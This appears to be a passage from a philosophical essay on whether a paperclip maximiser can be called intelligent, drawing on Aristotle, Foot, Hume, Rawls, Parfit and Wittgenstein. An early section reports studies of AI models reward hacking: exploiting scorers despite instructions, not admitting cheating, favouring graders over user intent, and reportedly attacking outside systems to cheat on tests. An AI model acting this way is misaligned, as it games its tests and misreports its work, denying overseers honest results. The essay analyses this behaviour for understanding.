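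Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, by contrast, aims to make paperclips whether or not anyone asked for them. A request might explain how the machine came to have this goal, but the machine isn't trying to fulfil the request. It achieves its goal by turning the Earth into factories.

The column also describes a programmer who didn't want his robot vacuum cleaner to bump into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions at the front bumper, so it learned to drive backwards. This popular kind of story, about machines that do what we say and not what we mean, doesn't support Armstrong, because the vacuum cleaner had no representation of what the programmer wanted and so couldn't have disregarded it. To test his reply, we need a machine that can state what the user wants and then does something else.

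### Machines that know the rules

Language models can often identify what a user wants. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* describes a dispute over whether this should reassure people who worried about AI. Critics say that getting an AI to understand common sense turned out to be fairly easy, so Yudkowsky and his colleagues should change their minds. They reply that the argument was always about getting an AI to care about human values, not about getting it to understand them. Yudkowsky makes the same point in a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay that critics often cite against him. Neither side now expects powerful machines to be incapable of understanding what we mean.

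Tests of language models have since produced cases in which a model seems to understand what was meant without caring about it. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave software and AI research tasks to several models, including OpenAI's o3. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, when asked to write a fast program, sometimes found and submitted the answer that the scoring system had already worked out.

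An early version of o3 did this sort of thing in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a collection of tasks, though METR may have missed some cases. On one task from another collection, RE-Bench, it did so in every run. METR suggests that the behaviour may have been more common on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring rule there, or because the tasks were harder.

After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. But on some other tasks it reliably said that its actions matched the user's intentions, so it didn't always recognise the behaviour as cheating.

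METR also varied the instructions for one task and ran the model 20 times with each version. Rogero's review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), reproduces the results as percentages, which correspond to the numbers below.

| What METR added to the instructions | Runs in which o3 planned to exploit the scoring |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 of 20 |
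| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

With so few runs, the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. But explicit instructions made little difference, and they should have helped much more if o3 had only been unsure what the user wanted. METR cautions that the model may have recognised that the story about Alzheimer's disease was made up, and that it may treat such tasks as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

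METR paid human testers more for better scores, but it knows of only one case in which a tester exploited the scoring as the models did. It adds that the testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

Rogero collects more recent examples. In early 2026, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the scoring in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one test. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, used another model to review 731 attempts at coding problems by Claude Opus 4.8, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The Cursor result is weaker evidence about understanding, because a model might look up an answer without realising that this was unwelcome. In July, OpenAI's models attacked other organisations' computer systems, apparently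 to cheat on their tests. Those models could carry out a complicated plan, whatever else they may have lacked.

### Knowing, excusing and not noticing

These cases support Armstrong's claim that a system can represent what a user wants without acting on it. They don't show how often this happens, and some of the evidence suggests that the truth is more complicated.

Britain's AI Security Institute reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. It also reports that the models did not reliably admit this when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. The models had to find hidden strings in simulated computer systems while following set rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's cheating rate at about 14%. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI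 model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time when asked afterwards.

The models may have known it wasn't allowed and not said so, or they may never have considered whether it was. They may also have persuaded themselves that it was allowed. Rogero cites a study by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking cases came with an explicit written rationale. Thaman thinks this suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving, and people do the same.

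Even o3's ten answers of "no" need careful interpretation, because a model that can classify a plan correctly when asked may not have considered the matter when it made the plan. OpenAI shared a small sample of o3's private reasoning with METR, which found it very similar to what the model had said openly about its exploits. This makes it less likely that the model invented its explanations afterwards, but it doesn't show what, if anything, it is like for a model not to care.

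### Why this is not a paperclip maximiser

None of these results shows that a model's one final goal is a high score. METR gives models no reward for high scores during its tests. It thinks that o3 learned to exploit scoring in training, where doing so earned rewards, and still does it in tests that resemble its training. A model can have such a habit without pursuing a single goal in everything it does.

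o3 also usually described its exploits openly. A system that cared only about its score would have had a reason to hide them, since METR regularly looks for exploits and excludes the results. METR thinks this openness might disappear if developers punished exploits whenever they detected them.

The behaviour also varies a good deal. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios and found that o3 exploited the rules by far the most, often after being told not to. Changes in the set-up also affected the models' behaviour. Rogero notes that some models that behave well on standard tasks start exploiting the scoring on harder versions. This looks like a student who cheats only when stuck, but a machine that pursued only high scores might also do honest work whenever that was the easiest way to get them.

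The best evidence of something more like a goal comes from a study of o3 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero also describes. The researchers trained copies of the model to hold particular beliefs about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward, then observed which it followed when the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, increasingly so as its original training went on. This shows which consideration tends to prevail in a conflict, but not that the other has no weight, or that the model would use all its abilities to get high marks in every situation, as a paperclip maximiser would to get paperclips.

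The o3 case also gives Mitchell some support. She argues in her column that an AI's goals probably couldn't be "easily inserted" and would have to develop through its social and cultural upbringing. Nobody inserted the goal of cheating into o3, and its grasp of common sense came from an enormous amount of human writing. But she also expected a generally intelligent machine's common sense and values to restrain how it pursued its objectives, and knowing what the user wanted often did very little to restrain o3.

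### The corporation and the horse

An independent researcher who wrote about the Munk debate later in 2021 thought Russell and Mitchell had been using "intelligent" to mean different things. Russell meant the ability to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many possible goals, and Mitchell meant something more like being friendly and helpful. The researcher normally used the word as Russell did but suspected that Mitchell's use might be closer to everyday English.

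He gave the example of a corporation that very effectively pursues a short-sighted goal and never reconsiders it. He would call it powerful, but "intelligent" might not seem the right word. Yet "intelligent" seemed to him a very good word for the way a dog or a horse responds to him, even though a horse has little influence over the future. On this view, it wouldn't be unreasonable English to say that a paperclip maximiser isn't intelligent.

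Technical definitions tend to miss that people call animals such as horses intelligent for being responsive to them, just as the people at Sternberg's railway station included social competence in their idea of intelligence. But a responsive horse also understands something about its rider, so we can't tell from this example whether people are praising the understanding or the friendliness. A horse that knew exactly what its rider wanted and always did the opposite would be a bad horse to own, but its owner might well still call it clever.

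The corporation is a less convincing example, because it is short-sighted as well as rigid. A tobacco company might instead plan decades ahead, adapt to every new law and have the sole goal of selling more cigarettes. Its competitors would readily call its strategy intelligent. They might hesitate to call the company itself intelligent, but they would probably hesitate over a well-run hospital too, since neither is a single mind.

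The way we use the word "cheating" also counts against the idea that, in everyday English, an agent must do what others meant to be called intelligent. If a pupil gets full marks by copying the answer sheet, a teacher who accuses him of cheating assumes that he knew he wasn't supposed to copy it. She may call him lazy or dishonest, but she would call him stupid only if he had thought she wanted him to copy.

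## Is judging one's own ends part of intelligence?

A machine may fully understand what people want and still pursue something else, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Some people would say that such a machine is still stupid in its choice of goal, because an intelligent being would examine that goal and see that it isn't worth pursuing. If they are right, judging which ends to pursue is part of intelligence, and the paperclip maximiser is bad at it.

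### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires a good goal as well as cleverness. People who have it deliberate well about what makes a whole life good, not just about how to become healthy or strong. Aristotle gives the Athenian statesman Pericles as an example, because he could see what was good for himself and for people in general.

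Aristotle grants that a clever bad man can deliberate correctly, in the sense that he works out how to get what he wants. But what he gets is a great evil, so he isn't a good deliberator in the unqualified sense, and is at most good at deliberating relative to a particular end. Similarly, the paperclip maximiser is extremely clever but has no practical wisdom.

Aristotle wrote in Greek, so his usage doesn't show which of the two qualities English speakers call "intelligence", and his translators disagree. W. D. Ross translated *phronesis* as "practical wisdom", while Terence Irwin used "intelligence" in his 1985 version and changed it to "prudence" in the second edition. Irwin's first choice would suit people who refuse to call the maximiser intelligent. But Aristotle concludes that nobody can have *phronesis* without being good. If *phronesis* is intelligence, then nobody can be intelligent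 without being good, which few English speakers believe.

Aristotle's examples of people who lack practical wisdom are also people we would readily call intelligent. He says that young men become excellent mathematicians but not practically wise, because practical wisdom takes experience. He also says that the philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras knew remarkable and difficult things but did not know what was good for them.

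Aristotle blames bad ends largely on bad character. He says that virtue makes us aim at the right ends, practical wisdom finds the means to them, and wickedness deceives us about which ends to pursue. (He also says that practical wisdom grasps the end, so the roles of virtue and practical wisdom overlap.) If he is right, more cleverness wouldn't give a bad person better ends, and it wouldn't give an already clever maximiser the practical wisdom it lacks.

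### Wise people who aren't clever

The philosopher Philippa Foot gave this distinction a modern form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she was central to the revival of Aristotelian virtue ethics, which starts from good character. *Virtues and Vices* (2026), an online summary of her essay of that name, explains that Foot saw cleverness as the ability to take the right steps to any end, and wisdom as concerned only with good ends. A wise man knows how to look after his children and wants to. He can tell what is important from what is trivial, unlike people who sacrifice health and friendship for wealth and status.

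Foot adds that some people are wise without being clever or well informed, because they make good decisions and know "what's what". A farmer might give excellent advice about marriage and quarrels but be unable to follow a railway timetable. His neighbours would call him wise, but probably not highly intelligent. The maximiser is his opposite, so if "intelligent" means having the quality the farmer lacks, the maximiser is intelligent.

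Foot's account also separates knowing what is worthwhile from wanting it. *Phillipa Foot*, a set of University of Idaho course notes, explains that someone may know the proper goals of life, and even how to reach them, but lack the will to pursue them. The maximiser could know a great deal about such goals. It might correctly advise a steel supplier to spend more time with his children, if a contented supplier delivered more steel. But it would have no wish for the supplier or his children to do well, and it isn't obvious that lacking such a wish makes someone less intelligent.

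Foot went further in her later work. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Philippa Foot* describes her view that practical rationality requires people to give more weight to what protects and sustains human life than to what is merely pleasant. The maximiser fails this requirement. But earlier, in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that a man who rejects morality can be convicted of "villainy but not of inconsistency", although she still thought it irrational not to care about one's own interests. One can therefore take ends very seriously, as she always did, and still doubt that everyone with terrible ends is irrational, let alone unintelligent.

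### "I did it deliberately"

Aristotle and Foot both use deliberate mistakes to distinguish skills from virtues. A teacher who misspells a word on the blackboard to illustrate a point is no worse at spelling, and "I did it deliberately" is a complete defence. But a man who has treated someone unjustly makes things worse by saying he did it deliberately. Aristotle groups practical wisdom with the virtues because he thinks someone who errs in it willingly is worse than someone who errs by accident.

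We can apply the same test to intelligence. A chess player who loses on purpose to please a child is no less intelligent for losing, and someone who deliberately fails an intelligence test to avoid conscription may have been shrewd. Intelligence seems to be like spelling, in that failing on purpose doesn't count against it. If the maximiser explains that it took a hospital apart on purpose, for the steel, we no longer have reason to call it incompetent, but we have much more reason to call it unwise.

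People call some deliberate acts stupid, such as jumping off a garage roof for a bet. They usually mean that the jumper should have foreseen the broken leg, or that he would come to regret it. If he foresaw it and never regretted it, they might call the jump "mad" or "pointless" instead, though some would still call it "stupid". This is some evidence, though not conclusive, that a system can be intelligent without judging its own ends.

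### Whose ends are the right ones?

If intelligence required good ends, we would also have to know which ends are good. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised this problem about wisdom in *The Methods of Ethics*. If wisdom implies right judgement about ends, anyone who thinks there is only one right ultimate end can't regard people who adopt a different one as wise.

It may be acceptable to make wisdom depend on having the right ultimate ends, but it would be absurd to do the same for intelligence. A philosopher who thought that only pleasure was worth having for its own sake would have to call Kant unintelligent for disagreeing. Philosophers have long disagreed about ultimate ends, and they have generally still considered their opponents intelligent.

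The refuser can instead require only that an intelligent being's end make some sense, as pleasure and duty do and paperclips don't, even if it isn't the right end. Foot's early work doesn't support this requirement, because her argument limits what a person can intelligibly call good. She imagined someone who thinks it a duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour, and argued that we can't understand this as a moral judgement at all without some special background that connects the clasping with human good or harm. The maximiser can pursue paperclips without calling them good or thinking that anyone has a duty to make them.

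### What reason can't do

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that final ends are not subject to reason. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that we use reason to discover truths, such as what causes what, but that these move us only if we already care about something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. If he were indifferent to money and everything it could buy, the sum would still be correct, but he would have no motive to work it out.

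Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He allows us to call a desire unreasonable only when it depends on believing in something that doesn't exist, or when the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. If I want a fruit because I think it is delicious, I stop wanting it when someone convinces me that it isn't. Even then, Hume says, the mistake was in my judgement, not in the desire. By this test the paperclip maximiser's desire is not unreasonable, since paperclips exist and its factories produce them.

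He also suggests how people might come to believe that reason chooses ends. Some desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are usually so calm that we hardly feel them and mistake them for conclusions of reason. Someone who says that any intelligent being would see that children matter more than paperclips may be making this mistake. That judgement depends on a kindness that nearly all of us have and the machine lacks, though it seems as unemotional and obvious as arithmetic.

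This is a good explanation of how the refusal could arise from an error, but it doesn't show that the refusal does arise that way, because it assumes Hume's theory, which many philosophers reject. Hume also says that it isn't contrary to reason for someone to prefer what they admit is their lesser good to their greater. Most people would call that preference foolish, so ordinary speakers don't seem to judge people entirely by Hume's standard.

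### The man who counts grass

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls describes a man whose only pleasure is to count blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. He is "otherwise intelligent" and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls says we would be surprised to meet such a person and would look for another explanation, for example that he might be neurotic and count grass to avoid other people. But if it is his nature to enjoy this and nothing else, and nobody can change that, Rawls accepts that a good life for him centres on counting grass.

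The man in Rawls's example is very like a paperclip maximiser. He has a narrow and seemingly pointless final goal, and he uses an unrelated ability to support his pursuit of it. Because he is human, the objection that machines can't be intelligent doesn't apply to him. Rawls calls him intelligent in passing, as though this needed no defence.

The word "otherwise" gives the refuser some support, because it may suggest that the counting is an exception to the man's intelligence. But someone with a bad knee who is "otherwise healthy" is still, broadly, a healthy person. Even if the counting detracts from the man's intelligence, his mathematics is enough to make him intelligent, as we would expect if people judge by resemblance to a prototype.

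In *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, Danaher uses the example of a man who greatly wants to count all the grass in the world to illustrate a disagreement between philosophers and economists. Philosophers sometimes consider such a person irrational, or even "mentally deficient", whereas economists generally don't assess what people want, only whether their preferences are consistent and whether they act on them. Ordinary speakers probably fall somewhere in between. Many would agree with the philosophers that something has gone badly wrong with the man, but would still consider him intelligent enough to teach algebra.

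### Pain on a Tuesday

Parfit's man, who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, is a harder case. Parfit stipulates that the man's indifference doesn't come from any false belief. He knows that an operation on a Tuesday will hurt more, that he will be the one it hurts, and that "Tuesday" is just a name in a conventional calendar. Bostrom replies that such a man may be irrational without being unintelligent. This reply depends on what Bostrom means by "intelligence", and Danaher objects to it for that reason. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), an earlier post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher calls the reply "a dubious definitional game". He thinks the example works, if at all, because people with great skill at prediction and planning couldn't keep up such an attitude.

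An invented case helps show why he might think so. A hospital charges £10 to change a booking. The man has a mildly painful operation booked for Wednesday, and the only alternative is an agonising one on Tuesday. On Monday he pays £10 to move it to Tuesday, because future pain on a Tuesday doesn't bother him. On Tuesday, when the surgeon begins, he cares about pain in the normal way, so he pays another £10 to move it back, having spent £20 to return to his original booking.

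A skilled planner could avoid this apparently stupid behaviour. On Monday he would foresee that he was going to move the operation back, so he would keep his money. Or he would pay for a booking that nobody could change, and suffer horribly on Tuesday as he had predicted. His planning would then be flawless, as Bostrom says it could be, but he would still have the same attitude.

Stanovich, who keeps the word "intelligence" for the abilities that intelligence tests measure, would call this man intelligent. Ordinary speakers may hesitate, because he knowingly arranges agony for himself and then hates every minute of it. They can criticise him by his own standards, since on Tuesday he criticises himself. But if they learned that he was a brilliant engineer, they would probably say that he was an intelligent man with an insane blind spot.

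The maximiser is easier to defend as intelligent than Parfit's man is. Its goal is the same on Monday and Tuesday, it never regrets having made paperclips, and it would spot the trick with the bookings at once. Anyone who counts Parfit's man as intelligent has no good reason to deny that the maximiser is, unless they think that hurting oneself on Tuesdays is a more intelligible aim than making paperclips.

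### Deliberating about ends

Several philosophers deny what we have assumed so far, that thinking about what to do means finding ways to get what we want. Their view gives the refuser the most support, because it makes assessing ends a kind of thinking. If they are right, the maximiser is worse at an intellectual activity, as well as lacking good character.

Aristotle says in the *Ethics* that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal people. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai disagreed in his 1962 paper "Deliberation Is of Ends". Choosing a means usually involves more than asking what works, because a means to one end can set back others, and we have to weigh those ends too. A doctor deciding whether to take a post in a distant city may have to decide how much healing matters to her compared with her marriage.

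Kolnai's point describes most human decisions well, but it applies to people because they have several competing ends. The maximiser has only one, so it measures every loss in paperclips and can settle any conflict between its mines and its factories by estimating which will produce more paperclips. It has no occasion to do what the doctor does. This leaves open whether it *could* weigh several ends against each other, though it must be able to predict fairly well how people will weigh theirs.

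The British philosopher David Wiggins made a different point in his 1970s paper "Deliberation and Practical Reason". People often start with only a vague idea of what they want, such as an interesting holiday or a satisfying profession. They have to work out what would *count* as an interesting holiday, rather than what would cause one. They may discover what they wanted only when they see that a week of walking would satisfy them and a week of museums would not.

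The maximiser can't avoid this so easily, because "paperclip" is vague too. Suppose it learns to build clips a few atoms wide, far too small to hold any paper. If these count as paperclips, it can make vastly more. It can't decide whether they count by asking which answer leads to more paperclips, since that depends on what a paperclip is. A person would ask what the clips were for, but the maximiser doesn't care about that.

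A paperclip maximiser's builders might have given it an exact test for what counts as a paperclip, leaving it nothing to work out. If they didn't, its goal is partly unsettled, and it will have to make the goal more precise, perhaps by an arbitrary choice. Wiggins's argument therefore shows that a machine needs either a very exact final goal or some way of interpreting an inexact one, but not that the interpretation must lead it to pursue something more worthwhile than paperclips.

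### New situations and old ends

The American philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that an agent whose ends are fixed will cope badly with new situations. His book *Practical Induction* (1997) opposes instrumentalism, the view that all practical reasoning consists in finding means to ends we already have. Roughly, he argues that our ends come from our upbringing and past experience, so they suit the circumstances we have already met and can become out of date when circumstances change. An agent that could reason only about means would go on pursuing its outdated ends, perhaps very efficiently, and would overlook whatever had come to matter since.

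Millgram concludes that we have to learn from experience what is important, roughly as we learn facts, and that pleasure, interest and boredom are part of the evidence. For example, a woman who moves abroad to become a judge might find that she dreads the court but looks forward all week to the choir she joined by accident. On an instrumentalist view, she has discovered a means to pleasure, whereas on Millgram's view she may have learned that music is worth making, which can guide her later decisions. In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), he calls human beings "serial hyperspecializers" because they can move from one specialised way of life to another and take on its goals and standards.

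This is a serious argument for counting the ability to judge one's own ends as part of intelligence. Coping with the unfamiliar is close to the core of what people mean by "intelligence", and the wasp in the story seems unintelligent because she can't do it. If fixed ends had the same effect on a larger scale, the maximiser would seem unintelligent too. Müller and Cannon also count reflecting on one's goals as part of general intelligence.

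Much depends on whether a maximiser with a single final goal avoids the problem if it can always revise its instrumental goals. It can revise almost everything that Millgram wants an agent to be able to revise. It can learn from experience that diplomacy matters, that its interest in copper was a mistake, and that an odd result in the laboratory deserves ten years of work. It could even have something like boredom, a signal to stop when a line of research is getting nowhere.

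The maximiser can't revise its final goal, and whether this makes it cope "badly" depends on the standard. If coping badly means making fewer paperclips than it could have, a fixed final goal does no harm. If it means missing out on music, the maximiser copes very badly, but that standard is an end it doesn't have. The judge who discovered the choir was failing by her own standards, because she had wanted a life she would enjoy and the court wasn't giving her one. Human ends often go out of date in this way because they are proxies for other things we want, which the maximiser's final goal is not.

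If a paperclip maximiser found that it could neither make more paperclips nor protect the ones it had, it would have nothing left to do, whereas a person in a similar position might take up something new. This is a real limitation, but not a lack of intelligence. A widower who never takes up anything new after his wife's death doesn't become less intelligent, though his friends worry about his spirits.

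In *Superintelligence 9*, a page for an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, readers discuss a similar question. One imagines a man with a severe intellectual disability who wants only to avoid pain, eat, sleep and have sexual pleasure, apart from a small wish to be more than he is. Magic gives him the power to make himself a genius, and he uses it. The reader assumes he would then no longer want only those things. Another replies that the man had other goals all along but had never been able to start on them. Someone else adds that a mind of human intelligence could value nothing except food and sex for their own sake, although human beings aren't like that.

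The example is persuasive because we know that people tend to find new things to love as they learn more. But people are born able to enjoy music, friendship and puzzles, so a sharper mind gives them access to pleasures they were already capable of. To expect the same of the maximiser, we would have to assume that it too has undeveloped interests.

### Questioning everything

People often think of intelligence as the ability to question what others take for granted. Philosophical Disquisitions observes that education encourages this habit, and that teachers often describe critical thinking as a readiness to challenge our assumptions about ourselves. A machine that never questioned its goal of making paperclips would seem to lack this basic skill.

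A paperclip maximiser can examine its own goal. It can work out how it came to have the goal, list every objection a philosopher would raise, and predict that nearly all people would find the goal ridiculous. It can also consider whether to do something else, but it will judge the alternatives by how many paperclips they lead to, so it will keep pursuing paperclips. People can reject one of their goals because they have others to judge it by, whereas the maximiser has only one, and reasoning better wouldn't give it another.

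A reader's comment below the post mentions Golem XIV, a superintelligent computer in a book by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. Golem says that it has no irrevocable tasks and no feelings, and that it can only be a philosopher, but it also says that it wants to find out what its existence is and where it leads. Although it seems to have freed itself from every purpose its makers gave it, it still has an end that it didn't reach by reasoning.

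"Judging one's ends" can therefore mean two things. It can mean working out how an end measures up to various standards, which the maximiser does very well. It can also mean giving up an end because it fails a standard one doesn't share. The maximiser doesn't do this, but hardly anyone else does either.

### Would it learn what is right?

This reply assumes that a standard can motivate the maximiser only if it already cares about that standard. Some philosophers think moral truths are different, because anyone who grasps them will be motivated by them. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, Danaher calls the resulting argument the "motivating belief objection". It is strongest when combined with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts to discover. On this view, a very intelligent machine would discover those facts, be motivated by them, and stop turning people into paperclips.

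The table sets out the steps, which mostly follow the numbered version in Philosophical Disquisitions, and says what each one is about.

| Step | What it is about |
|---|---|
| There are moral truths | Ethics |
| The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs | The concept of intelligence, and how anyone comes to know moral truths |
| An agent with accurate moral beliefs will be motivated to act on them | Moral psychology |
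| Accurate moral beliefs forbid some final goals | Ethics |
| So the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to have those goals | Conclusion |

Hume would reject the step about motivation, because he thought that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. Bostrom could have relied on this view but chose not to, since Hume may be wrong. Bostrom instead gives three replies that are meant to work even if some beliefs do motivate.

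One reply is that an agent could feel the pull of a moral belief and still make paperclips because it wanted paperclips more. Danaher doubts this. He expects moral beliefs to motivate very strongly if they motivate at all, because it seems part of their character to give decisive reasons. In his later post he says that a staunch moral realist will reject the reply for this reason. Experience supports Bostrom here, since plenty of people believe they ought to give more to charity and buy a new sofa instead. The realist can answer that these people haven't fully grasped the truth about charity, but a realist could explain away any counterexample that way.

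A comment in *Superintelligence 9* argues that this reply is nearly the same as Hume's theory. We can measure the strength of a motive only against other motives, so a moral belief that other desires always override in practice doesn't move the agent. The reply also has a small drawback for our purposes, because a machine with a moral motive that is always overridden has a second final goal. It therefore isn't strictly single-minded, even if it behaves exactly as though it were.

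Bostrom also replies that a highly intelligent machine might not have the relevant beliefs, because it might lack some further faculty needed to understand moral facts fully. In 2012 Danaher found this puzzling, because accurate belief seemed to him part of intelligence. By 2014 he took it more seriously. He compares it with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that evolution selects for survival, which needn't require true beliefs. An agent that only needs to get what it wants might similarly do without some truths. Danaher thinks a machine's builders would probably make sure it tended towards true beliefs, but he finds it harder to defeat the more limited claim that intelligence needn't lead to true beliefs in every domain we might like.

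This reply is harder to defend if the machine's intelligence is supposed to be general. Armstrong's *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* defines a superhuman AI as one that would exceed the best human at all or almost all tasks, and its examples of human-level performance include debating the proper role of religion in politics. If there are moral truths and people can discover some of them by thinking, it would be surprising for a machine that outdoes us at nearly every kind of thinking to miss them all. Ordinary speakers might well count that failure against its intelligence. They would have less reason to do so if the machine could argue any moral question brilliantly without believing its conclusions, as a barrister can.

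Bostrom's remaining reply is that an extremely intelligent system might be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires, so motivating beliefs couldn't affect it. In 2012 Danaher thought this did little more than restate the orthogonality thesis, because it assumes that someone could build such a system to pursue any goal. Two years later he still found such a system hard to imagine but guessed that it was possible. Even if it is, the reply doesn't help someone who wants to call the maximiser intelligent in the ordinary sense, because it isn't clear what learning or planning would be in a system with nothing like beliefs or aims.

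Bostrom says that self-motivating moral facts "need not undermine" his orthogonality thesis. *The Domain of Orthogonality*, an online essay, replies that they would rule out a large part of the range of possible goals and levels of intelligence. This objection seems right unless one of Bostrom's replies succeeds, and the one about missing beliefs has the best chance. Danaher has some sympathy with a version of the objection but is unsure whether it is true. Because a mistake could be disastrous, he recommends proceeding as if the thesis were true.

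That is sensible advice about safety, but it doesn't explain what "intelligent" means. Only one step of the objection is about intelligence, and that step also depends on how anyone comes to know moral truths. The other steps are about whether moral truths exist, what they forbid and whether they motivate us. People use "intelligent" correctly without a view on these questions, and someone who changed her mind about moral realism wouldn't have to learn a new meaning for the word.

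If the objection succeeded, it would limit which machines could exist without changing what "intelligence" means. A highly intelligent maximiser that had not yet considered ethics would also still be possible.

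## Is the refusal a matter of meaning or a failure of imagination?

Some people follow the arguments about goals and abilities but still say they can't imagine an intelligent being that wants nothing but paperclips. Bostrom, by contrast, writes that one can "easily conceive" of such a machine. Both are reporting what happens when they try to picture the case, and it isn't obvious why either report should be evidence about the machine or about the word "intelligent".

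### An easy picture

Critics of the orthogonality thesis reply that being able to imagine the machine settles little. We can also imagine a being that reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which it thinks never happened, and a few clever creationists come close to this. But we would still expect a machine that reasoned well in general to work out that evolution happened.

This is a good reply to anyone who argues that something will probably happen because they can imagine it. Bostrom claims only that such a machine is possible in principle, and the example rather supports his claim, because clever creationists exist and we do call them clever.

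Arbital considers a similar objection to the argument that there are so many possible minds that some must want paperclips. The objection is that, by the same reasoning, some must believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital concedes that a sceptic can say that both kinds of mind would be weak or defective in other ways. But a machine that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would make other mistakes, such as ordering the wrong amount of steel, and its measurements would keep revealing them. Wanting paperclips wouldn't impair its arithmetic, and no measurement could show that the want was incorrect.

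We can also picture something easily without learning whether it is possible. Bostrom points out that people say a vending machine is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate, or that a car doesn't want to start. Anyone who has seen a cartoon can picture a car that really doesn't want to start, but this doesn't show whether an engine and four wheels could want anything.

### The blue banana

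Dennett thought that people often misjudge imaginary cases because they don't imagine them as instructed. One of his targets was the philosopher Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, it seems obvious that she learns what red looks like. Jackson concluded that the physical facts leave something out.

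Dennett replies that hardly anyone imagines Mary knowing *every* physical fact. They imagine her knowing a great deal, which is much easier, and that Mary would of course learn something. In his version of the story, Mary's captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana, and she says at once that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. She recognises the colour by its effect on her nervous system, having worked out in advance exactly what effect each colour would have. Dennett uses this to argue that the usual version doesn't prove Mary learns something, though he doesn't claim to prove that she learns nothing. He calls the general error "mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity".

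We can do the same with the paperclip maximiser. Suppose a journalist tries to embarrass it by asking what all the paperclips are for. It tells her that they aren't for anything, explains why her readers will find this sad, and answers her next three questions before she asks them. Then it asks whether her newspaper has any scrap steel it could make into paperclips. Anyone who pictured a machine too dim to understand the question pictured the wrong machine. The example doesn't prove that a maximiser this intelligent could exist, but it does show that the description of a paperclip maximiser doesn't imply that it is dim.

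Dennett's warning applies to Bostrom too. Many philosophers say they can imagine "zombies", beings that behave exactly as we do but have no consciousness. Dennett thinks these philosophers are imagining zombies badly, and would find the idea preposterous if they did it properly. Someone who finds the maximiser easy to imagine might likewise have left out the part that would make it difficult.

### When "I can't imagine it" states a rule

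An inability to imagine something isn't always a failure of imagination. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein points out that people who say they can't imagine the opposite of something needn't mean that their "powers of imagination are unequal to the task". Patience, for example, is a card game for one. A woman who says that she can't imagine four people playing patience against each other is telling us what counts as patience.

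Wittgenstein's example is "Every rod has a length". If someone says two tables are the same length, we can imagine this being false by picturing one table sticking out past the other. But we have no idea what a picture of a rod without a length would show. Wittgenstein thinks the sentence about rods gives a rule for the use of words, though it looks like a discovery. He calls such sentences "grammatical".

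The refuser might be stating a rule of this kind. To find out, we can ask her exactly what she can't picture. If she can picture the mines and the interview with the journalist, and objects only to the word "intelligent", her imagination hasn't failed. It has failed if the machine she pictures keeps giving the journalist silly answers.

A speaker can be wrong about the rules, though. Anyone can check in a book of card games that patience is for one player. A rule that intelligent beings must have sensible ends is much harder to support, because people readily speak of intelligent fraudsters and brilliant obsessives.

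Wittgenstein also provides an argument against people who find the case easy. Knowing what "it is five o'clock here" means doesn't tell us what "it is five o'clock on the sun" means. Saying that it is the same time there as here explains nothing until we know when to call the times "the same". We could picture a grandfather clock on the sun with its hands at five and still not know what we were saying. "It is intelligent just as we are, but with a different goal" might be equally empty, even if we can picture the factories.

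That comparison seems too harsh. We ordinarily tell the time by the sun's position in the sky, and that method doesn't work on the sun itself. But most of our usual ways of telling whether someone is intelligent still work on the maximiser. We can give it an unfamiliar problem, see whether it learns from a mistake, and ask it to explain its reasoning. Wittgenstein says it seems absurd to think of a stone as having sensations, but that when we look at a wriggling fly, pain "seems able to get a foothold". The idea of intelligence gets a similar foothold when a machine corrects its own theory of metals.

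### How carefully must we imagine?

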